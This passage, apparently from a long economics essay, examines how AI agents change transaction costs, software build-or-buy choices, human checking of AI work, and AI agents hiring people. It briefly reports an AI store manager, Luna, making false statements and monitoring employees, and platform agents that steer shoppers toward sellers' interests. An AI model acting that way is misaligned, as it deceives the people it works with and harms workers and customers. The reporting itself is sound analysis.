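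Overhead could create such a date. If Alice's speed doubled every year and her three minutes with Betty never changed, Betty could work out that Alice would stop gaining from her $300 fee after two years. A whole economy would be much harder to predict, because people would do thousands of jobs with different overheads, and those jobs would disappear at different times. That uncertainty might help, since Salib said it was important that it not be obvious that people's comparative advantage would run out before long. Filan asked whether that meant nobody should look into it. Salib considered this, but on balance preferred to know, because people could then use the law to influence what happened.

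One of his suggestions was to let AIs keep their rights only if they complied with rules that slowed AI progress without stopping it. That could keep trade going longer even if explaining never got any faster. If Alice's speed doubled every two years instead of every year, Betty's $300 fee would stay worth paying for four years rather than two.

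## How AI changes what people buy and what they do themselves

People who use AI still choose between hiring someone and doing the job themselves, and AI can make either option more attractive. It can do the searching, haggling and paperwork that discourage people from buying. It can also help them make things they used to buy.

### Letting an agent do the dealing

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and that AI agents could do this work very cheaply.

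Suppose a woman with a leaking pipe has a quote from one plumber. Phoning seven more would take ten minutes each, which would cost her $35 if her time is worth $30 an hour. If she expects the best of the seven to be only $25 cheaper, she should accept the first quote. If an agent could contact all seven using $1 of computing power and three minutes of her instructions, the search would cost $2.50, and she could expect to end up $22.50 ahead. Shahidi and colleagues think agents may matter even more for things people would not otherwise have attempted.

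A customer who uses an AI agent still has to tell it what she wants. That is easy for someone selling a house, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to use agents sooner where their preferences are simple.

Agents could also change how people bargain. People often settle because they would rather spend their time on something other than haggling, but an agent uses only computing power, so it can start early and negotiate with many sellers at once. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because of what the employer might infer. If both sides agree in advance that their agents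 will ask every question the law allows, the employer can't infer anything from her agent's question.

Cheaper contracting would help most with small deals. Many disputes, like the one over Filan's stolen phone, cost more to pursue than they are worth. If an agent could prepare a claim for a dollar, more of these disputes would be worth pursuing, although someone would still have to judge the claim and make the loser pay.

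Identity checks may become more expensive before they become cheaper, because one person with many agents can pose as a crowd. Websites can require people to log in, but someone they ban can open another account. Shahidi and colleagues discuss stricter systems, such as the World Foundation's, which scans irises to establish that each user is a different human. If people could attach a reputation to a verified identity, strangers might be able to make deals over purchases that are now too small to be worth negotiating.

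### What the other side pays

The woman with the leak saves $22.50 partly at the plumbers' expense. If every customer asks eight plumbers instead of one, plumbers have to prepare eight quotes for each job. At 15 minutes a quote and $40 an hour, the seven extra quotes take up $70 worth of their time, much more than the customer saves. Plumbers would have to raise their prices, ignore most requests or use their own agents to answer them.

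Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. In their example, AI lets job applicants write tailored cover letters with almost no effort, so employers may receive far more letters than they can read carefully. One remedy is to charge for access. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents that collect their pages. If plumbers charged the $10 that a quote costs them, customers would ask for another quote only when they expected it to save them more than $10.

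Sellers may also respond by making prices harder to compare. The internet largely didn't eliminate price differences between shops, though many economists once expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this may be because people's time becomes more valuable as they become more productive, so they give up more by spending it comparing prices. Agents could do the comparing for them, but sellers could make that harder by adding fees and special terms.

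An agent may also put a seller's interests ahead of the customer's. Shahidi and colleagues call the agents that a shopping platform provides to its customers "bowling-shoe" agents. These are convenient and have detailed information about the platform, but they may steer customers towards whatever the platform prefers to sell.

### Agents in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked AI agents to choose a product for a typical shopper. Because they shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings and labels, they could measure how much each affected the choice.

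The agents preferred products that were cheaper, better rated, or in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still strongly favored some positions when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

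Some of their mistakes cost little. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Missing a 1% discount on a $20 stapler costs the shopper 20 cents, a small price for not having to shop. The preference for the top row could cost much more. If a shopper's time is worth $30 an hour, an agent that saves her ten minutes saves her $5, but she is worse off if it pays $40 for something she could have bought for $20.

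Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents, without inventing any features. In a quarter of the experiments, this significantly increased the product's share of purchases, in one case by almost 24 percentage points.

### Agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulation in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. A purchase had value for a customer only if it met all her requirements.

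When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the leading commercial models beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored requirements such as outdoor seating.

In the simulation, most agents contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned 100, whereas Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search exhaustively where people can only sample. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave replying quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering something better.

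Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments and may well do better. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer simple mistakes, but an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top. The researchers did not test people in the same shop, and human shoppers also tend to favour products near the top of a page.

### A market with real snowboards

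*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that the AI company Anthropic ran with 69 employees in December 2025. An AI spent less than ten minutes asking each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, and for how much. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once the bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

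Each deal had two sides, so the average employee took part in more than five deals. That is less than two minutes of explaining per deal, for items worth about $21 on average. The short interviews had drawbacks. For example, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

The trial probably made trading look easier than it would be elsewhere. The traders were colleagues, who had little reason to cheat each other, and the company supplied the money. The trial also had no comparison group of employees who bargained for themselves.

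Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it secretly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Employees rated Haiku's deals as just as fair as Opus's.

If the stronger agent cost $2 more per deal, then on these averages each side would gain by paying for it, whatever the other side did. But if both paid, the price would change by only about 23 cents, and each would be roughly $2 worse off. Bargaining could therefore become expensive again if people keep paying for better agents to beat each other. The money might not all be wasted, since employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

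### Writing software instead of buying it

AI can also make it cheaper to do without a seller. The best evidence comes from software, because AI coding agents can now write, test and correct a program from a description in ordinary language of what it should do.

The security company Blumira used to pay for an app that paired up employees for informal chats. According to IT Brew's *Some IT pros don't need SaaS vendors* (2026), its IT team built a replacement by describing what it wanted to an AI platform. The new app had extra features and left out some of the old app's personal questions. AI let Blumira make something it used to buy, much as the safety razor let men shave themselves instead of going to the barber.

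*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs a firm should compare when choosing between buying software and building it. A firm that buys software pays for the subscription, connects the software to its other systems, administers it and bears the cost of being locked in. A firm that builds its own has to write and check the program, move its data, host and maintain the program, and bear the cost of failures. The program needs only the features the firm uses, so a firm that uses an image editor just to crop pictures and remove backgrounds can build a program that does only those two things.

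Coding agents mainly reduce the cost of writing a program. Malo and colleagues leave open how the agents affect checking, maintenance and failures, which can cost more than writing the program. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common rule of thumb that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development. If writing a program is 30% of its lifetime cost, an AI that wrote it for free would cut that cost by only 30%. The rule comes from books and articles published between 1980 and 2002, so it may not hold for software that AI also helps to maintain.

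### Have customers actually stopped buying?

Investors worried that customers would use AI to make their own software instead of buying it. Klotz reports that an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026. TechTarget's *SaaSpocalypse?* cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that fears about AI had cut $1.6 trillion from the value of such companies that year. These figures reflect investors' expectations of what customers will do, and those expectations may turn out to be wrong.

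The technology news site The Information found at least five companies with 20 to 70 employees that had dropped Salesforce or HubSpot, which sell customer-management software, within six months. The details here come from 李's Chinese-language article *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*. Hank AI, a medical software company, gave up a $40,000-a-year contract and expected its own program to cost about $500 a year. Greenleaf Management, a property firm, had been paying a full-time employee and a consultant to manage its Salesforce account. It dropped Salesforce and two other suppliers, and says it saves about $100,000 a year.

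The companies supplied these figures themselves, and the figures may leave out a lot of staff time. At $60 an hour, $500 a year pays for only about eight hours of work. The Seattle Seawolves, a professional rugby team, cut their software spending by about $100,000 after four engineers spent four months building a replacement. If the engineers worked on it full time and each cost $10,000 a month, the team spent $160,000 on labour and would need more than a year of savings to break even.

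Large firms have more existing software and contracts to replace. The drugmaker Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, wants to stop relying on ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors for 80% of the work they now do for it. It hopes to save at least $10 million a year, but its chief digital officer admits that his team has resisted the change.

Surveys suggest that the practice extends well beyond these examples. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. In *The build vs. buy shift*, McKeon reports that 35% of respondents had replaced at least one tool. But McKeon works for Retool, which sells a platform for building such tools and surveyed its own customers and other builders.

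So far, there is little evidence of a broad fall in purchases. Malo and colleagues report that purchased software has risen as a share of American investment and that installations of the commercial programs they track have grown. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* puts ServiceNow's renewal rate at 97%. *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet* (Gaetano, 2026) finds only a small effect on the accounting software market.

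The surveys and the spending figures can both be right. A firm that skips one small purchase counts as much in a survey as one that cancels a million-dollar contract. Firms also seem to be holding back from new software more than they are cancelling what they have, and a supplier's renewal rate doesn't include contracts that were never signed. In interviews for YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series*, companies generally kept their existing software but asked whether AI could do the job before signing a new contract.

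### A subscription when everything gets cheaper

Suppose a firm with 40 employees needs a booking system. A subscription costs $12,000 a year, and choosing, negotiating, checking and administering it cost another $6,000 a year. Writing its own system would cost $30,000, or $10,000 a year over three years, plus $15,000 a year for upkeep. Buying is therefore cheaper by $7,000 a year.

AI then reduces every one of these costs. The table shows two ways this could happen. In both, writing the program becomes 80% cheaper.

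| Cost per year | Before AI | Upkeep gets much cheaper | Buying gets much cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | $12,000 | $10,800 | $8,000 |
| Purchasing and administration | $6,000 | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| **Total if the firm buys** | **$18,000** | **$15,300** | **$11,000** |
| Writing the program | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Upkeep | $15,000 | $9,000 | $13,500 |
| **Total if the firm builds** | **$25,000** | **$11,000** | **$15,500** |

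If AI is good at upkeep and sellers cut their prices only a little, the firm should build. If upkeep stays expensive while competition lowers the subscription price and AI agents handle much of the purchasing, it should keep buying. In the second case, the cost of building falls by $9,500 and the cost of buying by $7,000. But building was $7,000 more expensive to begin with, so its cost has to fall by at least $7,000 more than the cost of buying before the firm should switch.

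AI also makes software cheaper for sellers to write, so they can keep many customers by cutting their prices. Like the bolt supplier, they can spread the cost of writing it over all their customers.

The risk of failure can also change the answer. Suppose the firm's own system has an extra one-in-ten chance each year of a breakdown that costs $50,000. That adds $5,000 a year to the expected cost of building. In the case where upkeep gets much cheaper, the total rises from $11,000 to $16,000, and buying is again cheaper, by $700. A writer in INSEAD Knowledge argues that large companies buy software largely to transfer this kind of risk, along with the work of complying with security and data protection rules.

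Buying software also takes large companies a lot of work. *Vibe Coding Has Everyone Predicting the End of SaaS*, an article in Entrepreneur, describes a customer whose security review took three months, before it had paid for a single user. The article predicts that such hurdles will stop large companies from building their own software. But the customer had to do this review to buy software, so such reviews are a reason to buy only if a program built in-house would need even more checking.

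### Paying the AI company instead

Hank AI used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to write the program that replaced Salesforce. Firms that build software this way pay for access to an AI model instead of for finished software. Klotz describes the result as a mixture of making and buying, because the firm owns its code but depends on an outside AI provider.

The new purchase may be much smaller than the old one. If Hank AI's estimate is right, it now pays outside suppliers at most about $500 a year for something that used to cost $40,000. Malo and colleagues point out that a program written with AI doesn't have to use AI when it runs, so a firm may need the model only to write the program and occasionally repair it.

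If a program calls a model every time someone uses it, the firm has to keep paying the AI provider. Suppose the firm with the booking system replaces it with an AI agent that handles 50,000 requests a year at 30 cents each. The firm would pay the provider $15,000 a year, which is $3,000 more than the old subscription. The old system cost $18,000 a year in all, so the switch could still be worthwhile if building and maintaining the agent cost less than $3,000 a year. The firm would no longer buy booking software, but it would spend more with outside suppliers than before.

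Sanofi's plan also involves several new purchases. It is building AI agents with Claude Code and Cursor, and combining them with software from the start-up Elementum and data it stores with Snowflake.

Firms may also have to keep paying the old supplier if it holds their records. According to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*, ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now require outside AI agents to use metered connections to reach customer data. Moving the data elsewhere would avoid those charges, but that also costs money.

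A firm can also become dependent on its AI provider. If the model only wrote the code, the firm can cancel its subscription and keep using the program, or use a rival model to repair it. If the program needs the model in order to run, a price rise affects the firm straight away, and changing models means testing the program again. Running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would protect the firm from this dependence, but it would then have to buy the hardware and electricity and pay someone to keep the model working.

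## What it costs today to hand work between people and AI

If Alice gets faster at everything except dealing with Betty, their deal eventually ends, but if she gets faster at that too, it can last. Whether people and machines keep trading therefore depends on whether the cost of involving a person falls as quickly as the machine's own cost of doing the job. Little direct evidence exists, because AI systems that hire people are new and rare. But many firms now pass work back and forth between their staff and AI, and researchers have begun to study what that costs.

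### A six-minute step that costs twenty minutes

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI. If she uses AI, she has to tell it what she wants, check the result, and try again if the result is wrong. If each attempt takes *t* minutes of her time and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes her *t*/*q* minutes on average.

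She can also give the AI several steps in a row and check only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. A chain fails more often than a single step, because every step in it has to go right, but she checks only once per attempt. If a person takes over a step in the middle, the chain breaks, and someone has to check the AI's work up to that point before the person can start.

The numbers in this table come from an example in the paper, with a bookkeeper added to make them easier to follow. All times are hers, in minutes.

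| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | Chance the AI gets it right | Average time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy invoices into a spreadsheet | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Match unclear supplier names to accounts | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draw up a statement of what is owed | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If she considers each step separately, she should do the first two by hand and give the third to the AI, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Suppose she instead gives the AI all three steps and only checks the final statement against the totals her suppliers have sent her. The AI gets everything right about 26% of the time, so she needs 3.9 attempts on average. At four minutes each, that takes 15.6 minutes.

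The AI therefore ends up matching the supplier names, even though it gets this step wrong 70% of the time and she could do it herself in about half the time it takes her with AI. She has the comparative advantage at that step, but if she takes it back, someone has to copy the invoices by hand or check the AI's copy line by line. Doing the six-minute step herself would make the whole job about 20 minutes longer. On these numbers, the AI should keep the step unless its chance of getting it right falls below about 12%.

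This result depends on a quick final check that catches every earlier mistake. If checking any chain that included the invoices took ten minutes instead of about four, she should go back to doing the first two steps herself. The model also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. But an AI that got the names wrong because it lacked some information would probably get them wrong again.

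Computing power is free in the model, as it might be for a firm with a flat-rate subscription. Demirer and colleagues say that charging for each use wouldn't remove the effect. But it could make the effect much rarer. If the bookkeeper's time is worth $60 an hour, she should take back the first two steps once each attempt at a step uses more than about $2.67 of computing power. Chaining is therefore a stronger reason to leave people out when computing power is cheap than when it is as scarce as Noah Smith expects.

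### The order of the work matters too

Suppose a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each step it does well takes eight minutes by hand, or six minutes per attempt with the AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. Each step it does badly takes six minutes by hand, and the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, the worker is fastest doing everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does well are next to each other, she can give it both together and finish the job in about 24 minutes.

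As AI improves, it can also take over work in jumps. In another of the paper's examples, a small improvement in the AI makes it worthwhile to add a hard step to a chain, even though the AI fails at that step about 60% of the time. A person's job might therefore change little for years and then lose several steps at once. If the time each step takes stays the same, making the AI more reliable never moves a step back to a person.

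In the long run, a firm can also change which worker does what. Each boundary between jobs adds a hand-off, because the next worker has to learn what has been done and why. Demirer and colleagues use this to explain why a professor wipes her own board. A cleaner would do it for less, but the professor would have to find one mid-lecture and explain what she wanted while the students waited. AI could make hand-offs easier by writing the summaries that go with them, which would favour narrower jobs. But it could also reduce the skill that broad jobs require, which would favour fewer hand-offs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

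### Does AI take over neighbouring steps?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it actually did, and in what order people did them. They started with O*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Earlier researchers had rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. Records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed which tasks people used AI for.

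O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence. They also used a catalogue of 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, which practitioners had put in order. The catalogue has no data on AI use, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task, if there was one. By this measure, AI did 4% of the steps, compared with 13% of the tasks in O*NET.

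They ran three tests:

- **Do AI steps come in runs?** The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business catalogue. Both were longer than the runs in 1,000 random reshufflings, but an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs were a single step.
- **Do a step's neighbours matter?** When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the one whose neighbour it also did. The difference was about 11 percentage points at first, and 4 to 6 points after they allowed for the type of occupation or activity. Tasks two places away then made no clear difference.
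- **Does scattering reduce the use of AI?** In the business catalogue, groups did less of their work with AI when the steps suited to AI were more scattered. In O*NET, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The first test is the weakest, because runs of AI steps could appear even if nobody was trying to reduce the number of checks. People and language models both tend to put similar tasks next to each other, and AI tends to do similar tasks about equally well. The second test is better evidence. If some occupations simply used more AI for everything, tasks two places away should also have mattered.

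Changing the prompt ten times made little difference to the results, and the language model recovered the known order of other processes reasonably well. But the data show where people used AI and not where they checked its work, so the tests can't confirm that doing fewer checks explains the results. Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations rather than causal effects.

### More code than people can check

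Software companies record who checked what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

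The company approached the target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less clear how much of this was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

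Checking did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much work went unchecked. For every 100 changes the company handled before, it now handled about 310. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

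Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, but after adjustment for author, month and size, changes written with AI were merged about as often as others. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. These results offer limited reassurance, because a merge is weak evidence of quality once the check before it has become easier to pass, and some faults take a long time to show up.

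AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after adjustment for size. In open-source projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from AI agents were merged faster on average than those from people, although four of the five agents drew more comments. This may be because some of the agents had easier tasks, or because many of the changes were not reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

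People can also easily blame AI for differences that existed before it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, and later fell below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

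### Who does the checking

The company in He and colleagues' study had people check a smaller share of the code; it didn't find a way for them to check code much faster. That fits the concern that the human part of a job stays slow while the machine's part speeds up.

But the slow part here was people checking AI's work, whereas an AI that hired a technician would do the checking itself. Automated reviews spread to most of the company's code within months, which suggests that a machine may get faster at checking as well as at doing. It would then be like the Alice who always finds it worthwhile to hire Betty. The evidence is thin, because by the end about 90% of the code under review was written with AI, and the study doesn't measure how many mistakes the automated reviewers missed.

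The cost of having the machine do the job may not be falling steadily either. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. In April that came to roughly $19 per change, more than ten times the July figure. Part of the increase came from AI writing much more of the code by then.

### When a human check makes things worse

A check is worth doing only if it improves the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments, from 2023 or earlier, used much weaker systems than today's.

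Suppose a checker catches 60% of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly changes 4% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 80 answers out of 100 right, she corrects 12 mistakes and spoils about three good answers, which leaves about 89 right. If the AI gets 97 right, she corrects about two and spoils about four, so the result is worse than if she had done nothing. Her checking improves the results only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time.

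She could stay useful by getting better at spotting mistakes, or by checking only the answers for which the AI's confidence is low. But if she stays the same while the AI improves, eventually she won't be worth having even if her time is free.

He and colleagues' study can't show whether that point has arrived in software, because it compares developers who use AI with the same developers before they used it, not with AI working alone. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through with only automated approval. Its managers may have decided that a human check on those changes wasn't worth the delay, but they were also trying to meet a target that counted changes, not how well they were checked.

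### Leaving the hard cases to people

People can also do the part of a job that AI leaves undone. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often the cheapest arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Making an AI system almost perfect can cost far more than making it fairly accurate.

Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of damaged goods. It could build a system that handles 80% of the photographs for $20,000 a year, 95% for $45,000, or all of them for $150,000. The table shows the total cost per firm, including wages for the remaining inspections, when one firm builds the system alone and when several share it.

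| Share the AI handles | One firm | 10 firms share | 100 firms share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | **$40,000** | $22,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $50,000 | **$9,500** | $5,450 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $15,000 | **$1,500** |

A firm on its own should leave a fifth of the work to people. With ten firms, people should do a twentieth, and with a hundred they should do none.

Li and colleagues apply their model to computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 American occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts. They estimate that firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of the work in those tasks, measured by pay, mostly by automating parts of tasks rather than whole ones. When many firms share a system, the figure rises sharply, and the AI usually does most of each task it takes on. They expect language models to follow the same pattern, but they measured only vision.

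The claim that partial automation will often last is less certain than the cost curve behind it. The last few per cent may always be expensive to automate, but that expense matters less to each firm as more firms share it.

The photograph example also leaves out the cost of passing the hard cases to a person. If handing over a photograph costs as much as inspecting it, a firm on its own would pay $60,000 with the 80% system and $55,000 with the 95% system, so it should then choose the more accurate one. Hand-off costs can therefore reduce people's share of the work well before they eliminate it.

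### AI agents that hire people

In the examples so far, people mostly direct the AI, check its work or finish what it leaves undone. The dispute about trade concerns an AI that hires people, pays them and spends its own time dealing with them. A few services now let an AI do something like this.

The best-known website where AI agents hire people is RentAHuman, which its two founders launched on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can hire someone to deliver a package, take a photograph or attend an event. The person sends proof of the work, and the site then releases the payment. The site's front page shows the number of profiles, but not the number of completed jobs.

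The evidence on actual work is much less impressive than the publicity. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes two days in February 2026 in which its reporter earned nothing. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that some jobs had several applicants but still weren't completed.

In the most careful study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026 from a site built for AI employers. More than half were already marked as cancelled, though that doesn't necessarily mean anyone did the work and went unpaid. After he removed advertisements and other irrelevant posts, 779 listings remained. Accounts labelled as human posted 676 of them, while accounts labelled as agents or bots posted only 72, using just 20 different names. Most of the site's employers therefore seem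 to be people. Two rival sites had almost no listings; one had a single listing and the other had none.

Public listings don't show who got paid, so the available figures cover pay offered, not pay received. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes one agent offering $100 for someone to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and another offering $5 for photographs. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* gives a range from $1 to about $100 a task. According to Qazinform, many workers ask for about $50 an hour. At that rate, $5 pays for six minutes, including the time needed to find the job, travel to it and prove that it is done.

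That proof can be a large part of the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for a photograph, 31% for proof of identity and 19% for repeated checks or continued availability. If the proof takes 15 minutes, someone who wants $50 an hour needs another $12.50 for the job. An employer can spend less on checking by shifting the cost to the worker, but the joint cost of the deal doesn't fall, and the worker may turn it down. Three quarters of the listings from agents or bots asked for physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those from people. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because he chose the comparison after seeing the data and there were so few agents.

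In its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman reports larger projects, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages.

### A shop with an AI manager

A shop in San Francisco comes closer to ordinary employment. The start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

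Other reports describe more serious problems. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) says that Luna made false statements about the shop, monitored its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. AI wrote that summary, which isn't an official OECD view.

The shop shows that an AI can do the searching, bargaining and explaining needed to hire someone, but not that it could bear the cost of employing them on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. They can rely on the deal because they could sue Andon Labs.

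The shop also doesn't test whether Luna would rather do the work itself, because Luna has no body and can't stack a shelf. In the earlier condition for hiring, the time the machine would need for the job is effectively infinite, so even a very large overhead can't make doing the work itself the better choice. RentAHuman's physical jobs have the same limitation. A test would need an AI that could use a robot for the job and still chose to hire a person.

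People still do some of the managing. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs asked Luna, its AI agent, to review the case. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Any estimate of what it costs Luna to employ someone therefore has to include Andon Labs' staff time as well as computing power.

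## What people could fall back on if machines stopped trading with them

Suppose an AI stops hiring people because dealing with them has become more trouble than it is worth. How those people fare depends on their *outside option*, which is what a party gets if it makes no deal.

In Ricardo's original example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Without trade, England works 220 hours to make one unit of each. If it makes two units of cloth and swaps one for a unit of Portuguese wine, it works only 200. If Portugal then stops trading, England has to work 20 hours more, but it still has both cloth and wine.

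By the same reasoning, people whom machines stopped hiring could go back to working for themselves and one another. They would lose what they had gained from trading with machines, but they would be no poorer than if that trade had never begun.

### People who work for other people

A baker can sell bread to a nurse, and the nurse can treat the baker, whether or not any AI wants to hire either of them. Salib and Goldstein expect this trade between people to continue alongside trade with AI. If AIs have much more valuable things to do, people won't be able to afford them for many jobs and will hire each other, as they do now. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly suggests that compute may go to work such as mastering fusion or defending the Earth against asteroids, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged".

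People who couldn't trade with machines at all would face no competition from them either. Machines could take a baker's customers by selling cheaper bread only if those customers had something that the machines or their owners wanted in return. If people have nothing they want, a nurse can't buy machine-made bread and will keep buying from the baker.

The case is harder if machines want people's land but not their work. A nurse who owns a field could sell it for a lifetime's supply of machine-made bread. She gains, but the baker loses a customer, and people have one less field for growing wheat. If the baker owns no land, he has nothing to sell to the machines.

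The fallback could be better than today's economy. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to supply a steady stream of inventions, and a vaccine formula still works after the AI that sold it stops trading with people. The fallback could also be worse, because people who have relied on machines for a generation may no longer have the skills or equipment to replace them. If England had dug up its vineyards to concentrate on cloth, it would have to wait years for its own wine if trade stopped. Restrepo expects machines to take on bottleneck work, which includes feeding and sheltering people, so people could lose skills they need to survive.

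### A farm that can no longer pay for its land

To provide for themselves, people need land, energy, tools and skills, and they must be able to afford to keep using them. Suppose two adults rent a small farm. They eat part of the harvest and trade the rest with their neighbours, and the whole harvest is worth $8,000 a year. They pay $1,000 for energy and fertiliser and $1,000 in rent. That leaves $6,000, and they need $5,000 to live.

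A company then offers the landlord $3,000 a year to cover the farm with solar panels for its computers. The family has to match the offer or leave. The table shows what happens if the rent or the price of energy and fertiliser triples, and how the family would do if it owned the land.

| | Harvest | Energy and fertiliser | Rent | Left to live on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
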